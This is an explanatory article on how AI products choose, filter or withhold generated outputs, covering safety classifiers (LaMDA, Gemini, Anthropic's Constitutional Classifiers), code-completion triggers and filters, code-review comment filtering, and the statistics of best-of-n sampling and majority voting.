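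For about 12% of scenarios, none of the generators had written a grammatical response, so no ranker could have brought its error rate below 12%. The filter reached an error rate of 2.4% by rejecting every candidate in most of these cases, so at least one scenario in ten ended without a generated sentence. For such cases, Challa and colleagues suggest a fixed template such as "Here's your weather forecast" above a card with the data.

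Recall varied widely between the generators, which the average doesn't show. At 98% precision, the filter kept about 96% of the grammatical responses from two of them, 25% from a third, and 10% from a fourth, which retrieved and adapted existing sentences. A product that relied on this retrieval system would have shown templates most of the time.

The filter also had to be trained on the kinds of errors that the generators make. Challa and colleagues trained the same network on essays by students of English, and its precision on weather responses was at most 56.8%. About 58% of the test responses were grammatical, so this filter was no more precise than accepting every response. Students rarely make the generators' most common errors, such as repeating "with" several times in a sentence.

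### LaMDA's safety filter and quality score

Google's chatbot LaMDA used a filter for safety and a weighted sum for quality. *LaMDA* (2022) explains that the same model generated the candidate replies and predicted how crowdworkers would rate them. Scoring took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply, so it only had to process a few more tokens for each rating.

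The system first removed candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and showed the top one. A sensible reply makes sense and doesn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. A specific reply fits this conversation and not many others, and an interesting one is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity. The researchers chose the weight of 3 because it worked well on all their measures.

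Sensibleness alone would have been a poor score, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" gets 70% on it. With the weighted sum, a bland reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 scores 3.10, and a livelier one with 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40 scores 3.75. Trading some sensibleness for other qualities does little harm here, because a slightly less sensible reply is rarely dangerous.

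The table shows how crowdworkers rated the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, before and after the safety and quality work. The figures are percentages of replies.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 |
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 |

The share of unsafe replies fell from 12% to 5.4% in conversations where people had tried to provoke them. Not all of this drop came from selection, because the researchers also used the same scores to pick 800,000 of 2.5 million dialogue turns and trained the generator on them. The earlier system already drew 16 candidates and ranked them by likelihood and length, so the comparison is between two selection methods, with extra training for the newer system.

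### Harm filters that developers can adjust

Many current products generate a single reply and then use a harm filter to decide whether to release it. There is nothing to rank, so the filter works like a check on the top-ranked reply in a system that generates several.

Google's Gemini documentation, *Safety and content filters*, describes adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In each category, the filter scores a reply on how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, then converts both scores to ratings of negligible, low, medium or high. The developer sets a threshold for each category, and by default the filter blocks the reply if either rating reaches it.

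This differs from the cost-based rule for thresholds, which multiplies the probability of a bad output by its cost. A reply with a low probability of harm but high severity might have a small expected cost, yet even the most permissive blocking threshold stops it. If developers set their thresholds in Google's web console, the filter uses only the probability and would let the same reply through.

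A sample program in the documentation shows how strict the lowest threshold is. It instructs the model to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The harassment filter, set to block anything rated low or above, gives the reply a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31 and blocks it, so the user sees no reply. If the developer had chosen to block only high ratings, the reply would have passed.

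From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, these four filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Developers can't adjust the filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. When a filter blocks a reply, the system clears the text and gives the model no feedback, so retrying just samples another reply.

Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version after releasing it, so a developer who has calibrated a threshold can keep it until they change models.

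### Checking during streaming or afterwards

A check on a finished reply can use the whole text. A chemistry explanation may look alarming halfway through but turn out to be about safe disposal. The finished reply also provides more information than the request. For example, a question about killing a Python process sounds violent but has a harmless answer. *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes such a check for models that handle both images and text. Small classifiers assess the finished reply using the model's internal activations, and the system uses the results to decide whether to release it. The aim is to refuse fewer harmless requests than input checks do.

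The disadvantage is that the user sees nothing until the whole reply has been generated and has passed the safety check. At 50 tokens per second, generating a 500-token reply takes ten seconds. Most chatbots instead stream their replies, showing the words as the model writes them, but this rules out best-of-n on complete replies because the system has to choose a candidate before any of them is complete.

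A classifier that runs during streaming can stop a reply partway, but the user may already have read the beginning. In Anthropic's Claude API, a reply stopped this way ends with the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API doesn't include an explanatory message, so the developer has to write one. The developer also has to remove or change the refused turn before the conversation continues.

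Repeated checks also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies and the system runs 20 checks per reply, it interrupts about 2% of harmless replies, assuming the errors are independent. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) counted a harmless reply as refused if any periodic check flagged it. Its method refused almost nothing on seven standard benchmarks, while several other methods refused more. Those benchmarks contain mostly mathematics, coding and factual questions, but the method also did well on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

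### What output classifiers cost

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules, and used them to check requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 260 harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* had reported that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the extra computation and refusals limited how widely the system could be deployed.

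The second version uses two stages. A probe screens every exchange, reusing activations that the model has already computed. Only the exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and reply together and makes the final decision. This version adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

A hypothetical calculation shows why both compute use and wrongful refusals fall. Suppose the stronger classifier adds 30% to the compute needed for a reply, and the probe flags 3% of exchanges. The second stage adds only 0.9% on average. If 3% of harmless exchanges reach the stronger classifier and it wrongly blocks 2% of those, the system refuses 0.06% of all harmless exchanges. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself.

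These low figures apply to a narrow set of topics. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had much broader classifiers, covering most of biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because it counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks as well as mistakes.

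Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers block some requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch. After an update to the cybersecurity classifier that month, the system also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, a narrower biology classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the change to new training data and rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in detail. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about lab results or symptoms, but the system still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable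 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

When Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the system by default tells the user and has a less capable Claude model answer instead. This fallback makes a false positive less harmful, which justifies a stricter filter. Under the cost-based rule, the threshold for showing an output rises with the value of the alternative. The fallback also means a published benchmark score may not describe what users get. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report how much of the model's capability developers can count on in practice.

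Users pay some of the cost. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, if a classifier stops a reply midway, the user pays for the input and the text already streamed. If the classifier blocks the reply before any output, the user pays nothing in some categories but is charged in others, including biology. Anthropic says the categories it charges for are those with its lowest false-positive rates.

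### Should safety be an absolute constraint?

One view is that no amount of quality should make up for an unsafe reply. *LaMDA* describes safety and quality as "a minimum threshold for appropriate responses". The best argument for treating safety as a constraint is that the person who gets the better reply often isn't the one harmed. If a chatbot helps somebody make a pathogen, a weighted sum of safety and quality would count its clear explanations in the reply's favor, even though they don't benefit the people who fall ill.

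A constraint also doesn't require anyone to assign a numerical value to a catastrophe for every reply. Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking almost all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5: misuse in that field could be catastrophic, and the company judged frustrating users to be less serious. A fixed threshold is also easier to test, because a developer can measure how often unsafe replies pass it. With a weighted sum, the level of risk allowed changes with the quality of each candidate.

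The other side holds that withholding a reply can also do harm, so safety should be weighed against other values. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists making live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks such work may delay a treatment, and the filter's error rate does not measure that delay.

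A single safety score can also combine rules of very different importance. LaMDA's score covered rules against instructions for human trafficking, shocking profanity and financial advice about investments. If a system rejects every response that fails to meet a cutoff on such a score, profanity can rule out a response just as trafficking instructions can. The researchers considered the single score a key limitation because developers couldn't give the rules different weights. They also noted that they had written the rules for American society and that no single set could suit every culture.

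Defenders of weighing can add that every filter involves the same trade-off. A threshold of 0.80 allows some risk that a threshold of 0.90 would not, and a filter that allowed no risk would block every reply. The developer therefore weighs safety against usefulness when choosing the threshold, even if the system never does so for an individual reply.

The best rule also depends on what the developer wants to limit. Suppose two kinds of request are equally common, and for each the system can give a plain reply with a quality of 7 and no risk, or a bolder one with a 1% risk of harm. The bolder reply has a quality of 9 for the first kind and 7.5 for the second. If at most 0.5% of all replies may be harmful, the best policy is to give the bolder reply only to the first kind, for an average quality of 8. Subtracting one point of quality for each 1% of risk produces this policy. A single risk threshold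 either allows both bolder replies, which breaks the limit, or rules out both, which lowers the average quality to 7.

So a weighted sum suits a limit on the overall rate of harm, and a filter suits a limit on the risk of each reply. The weighted sum produces better replies on average, but in this example it puts all the risk on the people affected by the first kind of request. That may be acceptable if the harm is an awkward or offensive sentence, but a hard filter is the better choice if the harm is severe and falls on people who never used the product. Google's documentation describes a similar division, with fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data and adjustable ones for the rest.

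Weighing safety against quality also requires good measurements of both, and measurements of harm are less reliable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two AI judges from different model families classify the same kinds of replies. Their measurements of unnecessary refusals were very similar, but they differed substantially on whether a model had complied with a harmful request. A developer who relaxes a filter can therefore measure the drop in unnecessary refusals fairly reliably, but may need several AI judges, or human reviewers, to measure how much more harm gets through.

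## When should a product show nothing?

Code completion provides the best public evidence on this question. As a programmer types, the editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model and displays the suggested continuation in gray. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, Escape to dismiss it, or ignore it and keep typing. Usually the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, so showing nothing does little harm, while a bad suggestion interrupts their concentration. The editor also logs how the programmer responds to each suggestion, which gives its developers far more evidence than they would have for most products.

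### Trigger models and filter models

A completion system can decide to show nothing either before or after it generates a suggestion. A trigger model first decides whether to generate one, and a filter model then decides whether to show it.

The trigger runs before the model generates a suggestion, so it can use only information such as the programming language, the characters around the cursor, the user's typing speed and their response to the last suggestion. The filter can also use the suggestion itself, for example by measuring its length or checking whether the code would compile. This should make the filter more accurate, but it runs after the system has generated the suggestion. A trigger that blocks a request avoids both the computation and the interruption.

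Rejections are hard to learn from because they have more than one cause. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) point out in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that the generator may have been unable to write a good suggestion, or the user may not have wanted one just then. The surrounding code helps predict the suggestion's quality, and the user's recent behavior helps predict whether they want one. To train their trigger, the researchers treated every suggestion requested with a keyboard shortcut as wanted, even if the user then rejected it. These rejected requests made up 47% of the test examples in which the trigger was supposed to call the generator.

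### Copilot's filter and CDHF

In 2022, Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the editor extension for GitHub Copilot and found a small model that decided when to request a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes it as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the user's response to the previous suggestion, and the last characters before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it, presumably because the expression was already complete. If the score was below 0.15, the extension showed nothing. The extension's code called this number a "contextual filter score", but the model ran before generation, so it was a trigger rather than a filter on finished suggestions. Jackson and colleagues guess that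 it predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion, though GitHub had not published what it was trained on.

A similar model did badly in a live test. De Moor and colleagues trained a logistic regression with nearly the same inputs on data from their own completion tool, then had 34 developers use the tool for two weeks with different triggers. The regression blocked 29% of requests, and the acceptance rate was 0.62%, compared with 1.42% when almost every request went through. A small transformer that read the code as well as the usage data blocked 34% and had an acceptance rate of 1.44%. The regression's result rests on a few dozen acceptances, so the habits of a couple of users could have affected it. But the regression had classified about three-quarters of cases correctly on recorded data, so accuracy on recorded data may reveal little about how well a model will work in live use.

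Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used Copilot data to develop CDHF, short for "conditional suggestion display from human feedback". It estimates the value of showing a suggestion from its chance of acceptance and its delay. In a simplified version, suppose that accepting a suggestion saves s seconds of typing, and that waiting for it and reading it take c seconds whether or not the user accepts. Showing it saves time on average if its chance of acceptance, p, satisfies

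p × s > c

If accepting a suggestion saves ten seconds and reading it takes three, showing it saves time on average only when the chance of acceptance is above 30%. One more second of delay raises that threshold to 40%. CDHF estimates the chance of acceptance before generating the suggestion, when it can still avoid the delay, and again afterwards.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that CDHF could avoid generating 13% of suggestions and hide 25% of those generated. Users would have rejected 95% of the hidden ones. Copilot users accepted about 27.5% of suggestions in 2022. At that rate, users would accept 275 of every 1,000 suggestions, and CDHF would hide 12 or 13 of those 275, or about 4.5%. The 2024 study cites a more aggressive result, in which CDHF hid 53% of suggestions and users would have rejected 91% of those hidden. By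 the same calculation, CDHF would then hide about 17% of the suggestions users would accept. Both results come from replaying recorded responses, not from people using CDHF.

### The JetBrains study

JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, has tested triggers and filters on live users. In its cloud completion service, only 31% of generated suggestions reach the screen, and users accept 31% of those, or about 96 of every 1,000 generated. Many of the unseen suggestions no longer fit by the time they are ready because the user has kept typing. A perfect trigger could therefore skip about two-thirds of generations without changing what users see, and about 90% without losing an accepted suggestion.

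De Moor and colleagues built their trigger and filter with CatBoost, a program for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The trigger has 120 inputs, such as typing speed. The filter has a few hundred more, which describe the code sent to the generator, how the generator ran and the suggestion it wrote. In training, suggestions that the user accepted are positive examples, and those the user ignored or dismissed are negative.

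JetBrains also tried transformers, built on a code model with 100 million parameters, that read the code around the cursor. On recorded data, these could block more generations with less loss of completed code, but they improved the acceptance rate less than CatBoost did. JetBrains couldn't test them on live users because they might reveal private code memorized from their training data. The company also couldn't guarantee they would run fast enough on every user's computer.

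The live tests compared randomly chosen groups of users with and without each CatBoost model. In the trigger test, both groups also had a filter. The cancel rate is the share of shown suggestions that users explicitly dismissed, for example by pressing Escape or moving the cursor.

| Change | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
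| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Suggestions generated | – | – | – | −13.8% |
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The filter raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, partly because removing suggestions that few people would accept raises the rate even if the remaining suggestions are no better. The share of code written by completion fell in all three languages. If accepted suggestions stayed about the same length, the figures imply that users saw 35–42% fewer suggestions.

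Each group had so few users that the 10–14% falls in the share of code could be due to chance. Some loss is likely, though, because a filter can only remove suggestions, and users would have accepted some of them. The trigger test had more than ten times as many users and detected a small loss of 2.4%. Whether the filter is worth such a loss depends on how much the interruptions bother users, as in the cost-based rule for thresholds. JetBrains reports that its product is seriously worse to use with the filter off.

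The trigger saved less computation than offline tests had implied. JetBrains chose a threshold that blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of generations per user fell by only 13.8%. (This fall is statistically significant according to the paper's table but not according to its text.) An offline test replays a fixed sequence of requests and counts how many the trigger would block. In live use, if the trigger blocks a request, a programmer who would have accepted a whole line has to type it, and the editor may consider requesting a suggestion several more times. If both figures are right, there were about 8% more opportunities to request a suggestion (0.862 / 0.80 ≈ 1.08). CDHF's estimated savings come from the same kind of replay, so they may be too high for the same reason.

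### What acceptance rewards

JetBrains trained both models to predict acceptance, but a suggestion can have a high acceptance rate without being very useful. Suppose users accept a suggested closing bracket 90% of the time and a suggested 300-character function 30% of the time. The bracket saves an average of 0.9 characters of typing per suggestion, compared with 90 for the function.

GitHub optimized the original version of Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but acknowledges in *The road to better completions* that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize for "accepted and retained characters" as well, which are characters that a user accepts and does not soon delete. Early training runs then produced overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

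A count of accepted suggestions can miss a drop in how much accepted text stays in the file. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a live test in which one new model replaced two older ones. The number of suggestions each user accepted rose by 2.9%, well within the margin of error. The number of accepted characters still in place fell by 13.3% after 30 seconds and by 11.6% after five minutes, and users dismissed 12% more suggestions. Users may have deleted more of what they accepted, or they may have accepted shorter suggestions. The character counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but gradual deletion is unlikely because the drop was no larger after five minutes than after 30 seconds.

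Five minutes is also too short to show whether the code was any good. A programmer may accept a suggestion and put off checking it, and a subtle bug may stay in the code for months. De Moor and colleagues note that acceptance mainly tracks how productive users feel, and they cite a trial of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced developers felt about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. A rejected suggestion may still have helped, for example by reminding the programmer of a function's name even if the suggested arguments were wrong.

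Acceptance also depends on who is using the product. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The researchers' model predicted users' decisions with 92% accuracy on a balanced dataset. Its most important inputs were the editor version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. The researchers also used a 32-billion-parameter coding model to predict acceptance. The improvement they report over that model implies that it was about 49% accurate, no better than guessing.

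A filter with these inputs will often hide suggestions because of who would see them. That may suit someone who dislikes interruptions. But someone who rejected most suggestions from a poor generator would also see few from a better replacement, and would have little chance to notice the improvement.

### Training the generator to suggest nothing

A developer can train the generator itself to make a suggestion only when the user is likely to accept it, instead of adding a separate filter. The code editor Cursor did this in 2025 for its completion feature, Tab. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. A suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training for the highest average reward teaches the model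 to apply this threshold without having to output a probability. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

GitHub likewise trained its model for next edit suggestions to propose edits less often, adding training examples in which the right response was no edit. The model can suggest changes near the cursor as well as continuations. The table compares each GitHub and Cursor release with the version it replaced. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate roughly estimates the change in accepted suggestions.

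| Release, all in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three releases, users saw about a fifth to a quarter fewer suggestions but accepted nearly as many as before. This looks like a better tradeoff than the JetBrains filter's, but these releases also improved the suggestions themselves, so the result isn't due only to showing fewer.

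No single threshold for showing suggestions suits every user. Some GitHub users complained that its model suggested edits too early, while others wanted it to intervene immediately and continuously. The right threshold may also depend on how the suggestion appears. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that users dismissed 1.7% of suggestions shown as gray text and 5.3% of those shown in more prominent formats, such as a side-by-side rewrite. The suggestions also differed in content, so format may not explain the whole gap. But if prominent formats are more disruptive, a product should use them only for suggestions with a higher chance of acceptance.

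A product can avoid some unwanted suggestions without predicting whether the user will want them. Copilot's editor sometimes showed a suggestion again in a different format after the user had ignored it. When GitHub blocked these repeats without changing the model, dismissals fell by 22.4%, with no significant change in accepted suggestions or retained characters. Suggestions took about 4% longer to appear on average, partly because the editor could reuse fewer stored ones.

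### Hidden suggestions get no feedback

A filter biases the data for training its replacement, because users never respond to the suggestions it hides. The logs therefore can't show whether the hidden suggestions have improved, and they can also make bad suggestions look good. Suppose a filter hides most suggestions in test files because users used to accept only 5% of them. The few it shows must have had something else in their favor, such as a very simple continuation, and users might accept 60% of those. A new filter trained only on the logs could learn to predict that users will accept most suggestions in test files, and start showing the ones that the old filter was right to hide.

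To avoid this bias, JetBrains turns its existing models off while it collects training data. Users have a much worse experience without the filter, so the company can't keep it off for long and has much less data for training filters than triggers. In De Moor and colleagues' offline tests on PHP code, relying more on the trigger sometimes gave better results than relying on the filter, even though the filter has more information. They think the shortage of filter data may explain this.

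Showing a small random sample of the suggestions that the filter would hide is less disruptive than showing them all. If the system shows 2% of them, each one shown counts 50 times in training to represent the rest. About 1,800 shown suggestions would be enough to estimate a 5% acceptance rate to within one percentage point. A developer can also compare a hidden suggestion with what the programmer types next. If they match, the programmer would probably have accepted the suggestion. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the programmer would have rejected it, because people often accept code that they would have written differently.

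Cursor's method includes some of this exploration, because its model chooses actions partly at random and so sometimes makes suggestions in doubtful cases. However, the training calculation is valid only for actions chosen by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab gets plenty of responses in that time because it handles more than 400 million requests a day, but a smaller product would have to wait longer.

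### Comments on code changes

Automated code review involves the same decision at a slower pace. When a programmer proposes a change, a language model writes comments on it, and a filter selects which ones to post. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, has described its filter in unusual detail.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an Atlassian tool that filters its code review comments twice before posting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the comments, and an LLM judge removes those that don't fit the code. A small classifier then predicts whether each remaining comment will lead to a code change, and the tool posts only those that score above a threshold. Atlassian trained the classifier on more than 50,000 earlier comments, labeled by whether the programmer later changed the line they referred to, and chose the threshold through live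 tests. In one week in July 2025, 38.7% of the posted comments led to a change, compared with 44.5% of comments by human reviewers.

The researchers also removed each check in turn and measured how well the comments matched those of human reviewers. The classifier made a large difference and the LLM judge made very little, even though the judge takes more computation. One likely reason is that an accurate comment, such as a request for a blank line, may still not be worth acting on.

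The classifier did not transfer well to new projects at first. Atlassian had trained it on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of projects. When the company extended the reviewer to all its internal projects, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to 33%. It returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the classifier on comments from the wider set. Replacing GPT-4o, the model that wrote the comments, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet made little difference. A filter can therefore keep working when the generator changes, but the developer has to check each time.

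A changed line is better evidence than a press of the Tab key because it takes the programmer more work, but the programmer may have changed the line for another reason. Uber instead runs its own reviewer five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if none of the runs produces a similar one (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). By this measure, programmers address about 65% of its comments. The figure isn't comparable with Atlassian's because the tests differ.

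Direct feedback could explain why a comment failed, but it is harder to get. Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. GitHub's reviewer posts no comments in 29% of reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. For feedback, it relies on the same kind of buttons and on whether programmers fix the problems it reports. Since August, GitHub has also let programmers give a reason when they mark a comment as resolved (GitHub, 2026). These reasons could help separate wrong comments from correct but unimportant ones.

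Automated code reviewers also lose feedback on the comments they suppress. Uber's system sets separate thresholds for different languages and types of comment, and suppresses whole categories that programmers have found unhelpful, such as remarks on style. Programmers can't rate comments they don't see, so Uber would have to post some from a suppressed category again to find out whether a newer model writes better ones.

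## How many candidates are worth drawing?

If each candidate is correct with probability p and the draws are independent, a system with a perfect selector, such as a proof checker, succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each candidate independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% with five candidates and 97% with ten. Each extra draw adds less than the one before, because it helps only if all the earlier ones failed. The fifth adds 7 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.

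The formula describes one request, but a developer usually sets one n for many requests, and p varies among them. Suppose p is 59% for half of the requests and 1% for the other half. The average is still 30%, but ten candidates include a correct one for only 55% of requests, instead of the 97% expected if p were 30% for every request. Almost every easy request gets a correct candidate within ten draws, but nine in ten of the hard ones get none.

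### Correlated candidates

When p varies like this, candidates for the same request are correlated, because a wrong first candidate suggests that the request is hard. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the pollsters' correction to language models. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two candidates for the same request, n candidates are worth

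n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this effective number is about 9, and no number of draws can raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10. In the example with easy and hard requests, ρ is 0.40, so 100 candidates are worth about 2.5.

The effective number measures how precisely we can estimate the generator's average success rate from the candidates, not the chance that at least one candidate is correct. In the same example, at least one of 100 candidates is correct on 82% of requests, but putting the effective number, 2.5, into the first formula would give less than 60%.

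Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation ρ from the 10,000 attempts per problem published by Brown and colleagues, and got values between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 attempts at one problem therefore give about as much information as two independent ones, and a developer learns more by adding problems. The correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty. Bay and Yearick also compared five separate runs of another model on the same problems, and found a correlation of about 0.0007 after accounting for difficulty. Repeated draws on one prompt are practically independent, so a system with a perfect selector can keep benefiting from them.

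Correlation is a bigger obstacle to improving the score itself. A developer might ask a judge model to rate each candidate ten times, but *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the least correlated ratings, twenty were worth only 1.89. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), votes from five models were worth about 1.6 independent votes.

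### Where a majority vote levels off

A system without a reliable verifier may use a majority vote, which takes few draws to find the generator's most common answer. Suppose the generator gives one answer 30% of the time, another 15% of the time, and many rarer answers the rest of the time. With ten candidates, the 15% answer gets more votes than the 30% answer about one time in six. With 64, this happens about 3% of the time.

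Suppose a model's two most common answers appear in 30% and 15% of draws, and the system picks the answer that appears most often. If the 30% answer is correct, drawing more candidates helps. If the 15% answer is correct, the vote picks it about 3% of the time with 64 candidates, compared with 15% for a single draw, even though at least one of the 64 is almost certain to be correct.

As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. They measured it on a public dataset in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% accuracy with about 64 candidates and improved little after that, while coverage, the share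 of problems with at least one correct candidate, reached 88%.

The vote settled quickly because the attempts kept producing the same few answers. On the typical problem, two random attempts agreed as often as if the model had been choosing among 13 equally likely answers. The correct answer could also win without a majority, because the wrong attempts were split among many values. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where wrong attempts outnumbered correct ones.

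The ceiling is higher for stronger models on easier problems. On grade-school problems, voting accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct leveled off at 87%, although coverage was close to 100%. Bay and Yearick suggest raising the ceiling by making candidates more varied, through different prompts, more random sampling or several models, but they have not tested this.

### When the error rate keeps falling

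The reranking laws that Farinhas and colleagues derived in 2024 are more optimistic. They prove that even some imperfect rerankers reach an error rate of zero as the number of candidates grows. In one of their models, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, the reranker's chance of choosing each candidate is a fixed fraction q of its chance of choosing the next better one. If each candidate is unacceptable with probability ε, the error rate with N independent candidates is

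[(q(1 − ε) + ε)^N − q^N] / (1 − q^N)

If the generator fails 30% of the time (ε = 30%) and the reranker is imperfect, with q = 0.5, the error rate is 8.8% with five candidates and 1.2% with ten. With many candidates, the error rate falls as it would with a perfect reranker and a generator that fails 65% of the time.

This result depends on the strong assumption that adding candidates barely lowers the reranker's chance of choosing the best one. With q = 0.5, that chance is about 50% whether there are ten candidates or a thousand. If the chance of being chosen instead falls in equal steps from the best candidate to the worst, the reranker picks the best of a thousand only 0.2% of the time, which is why its error rate stops falling near ε². A majority vote violates the assumption more severely, because its chance of choosing a correct candidate falls towards zero on problems where the most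 common answer is wrong.

Farinhas and colleagues also prove that when requests differ in difficulty, the error rate falls more slowly as candidates are added, but it keeps falling unless the generator never succeeds on some requests. With a perfect reranker, the error rate then follows a power law instead of falling exponentially. To fit the law to real data, they had DeepSeek-Coder 7B write 200 programs for each of 400 short Python problems. Their fitted curve implies an error rate of 24% with one candidate, 11% with ten and 5.5% with 100. Halving the error rate takes about nine times as many candidates. If each candidate had independently had the same 24% chance of failing on every problem, ten would have brought the error rate below one in a million.

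The fits for real rerankers are less encouraging than the theorems. Voting on program outputs and ranking translations with a quality model were both close to the weakest rerankers that the proofs cover. For such rerankers, a guarantee about unlimited candidates has little bearing on results with 50 or 200. Minimum Bayes risk selection had fewer failures than the quality model on medical translations, but it had an advantage because it chose translations using the same similarity measure that the researchers used to decide which ones were acceptable.

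### When to stop drawing

A fixed n wastes draws when an early candidate is excellent. Kalayci and colleagues treat the decision whether to draw another candidate as a version of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A player faces closed boxes with prizes of unknown value. Opening a box costs c, and the player can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. Here each box is a candidate and its prize is the candidate's score.

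Suppose the best score so far is M. Another draw with score v improves on it only if v is higher, so the expected gain is the average of

max(v − M, 0)

This gain shrinks as M rises. Let τ be the value of M at which the gain equals c. While M is below τ, the gain exceeds c, so another draw is worthwhile. Once M reaches τ, the gain no longer exceeds c, and it never will again because the best score cannot fall. The best rule is therefore to draw until a candidate's score reaches τ.

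Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best score so far is M. A new draw beats M with probability 1 − M, by an average of (1 − M)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − M)²/2. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, the expected gain equals the penalty when M is 0.8, which gives the stopping threshold τ = 0.8. One candidate in five scores that high, so the system needs five draws on average, for an average total penalty of 0.10. The candidate it shows scores 0.90 on average, for a net value of 0.80.

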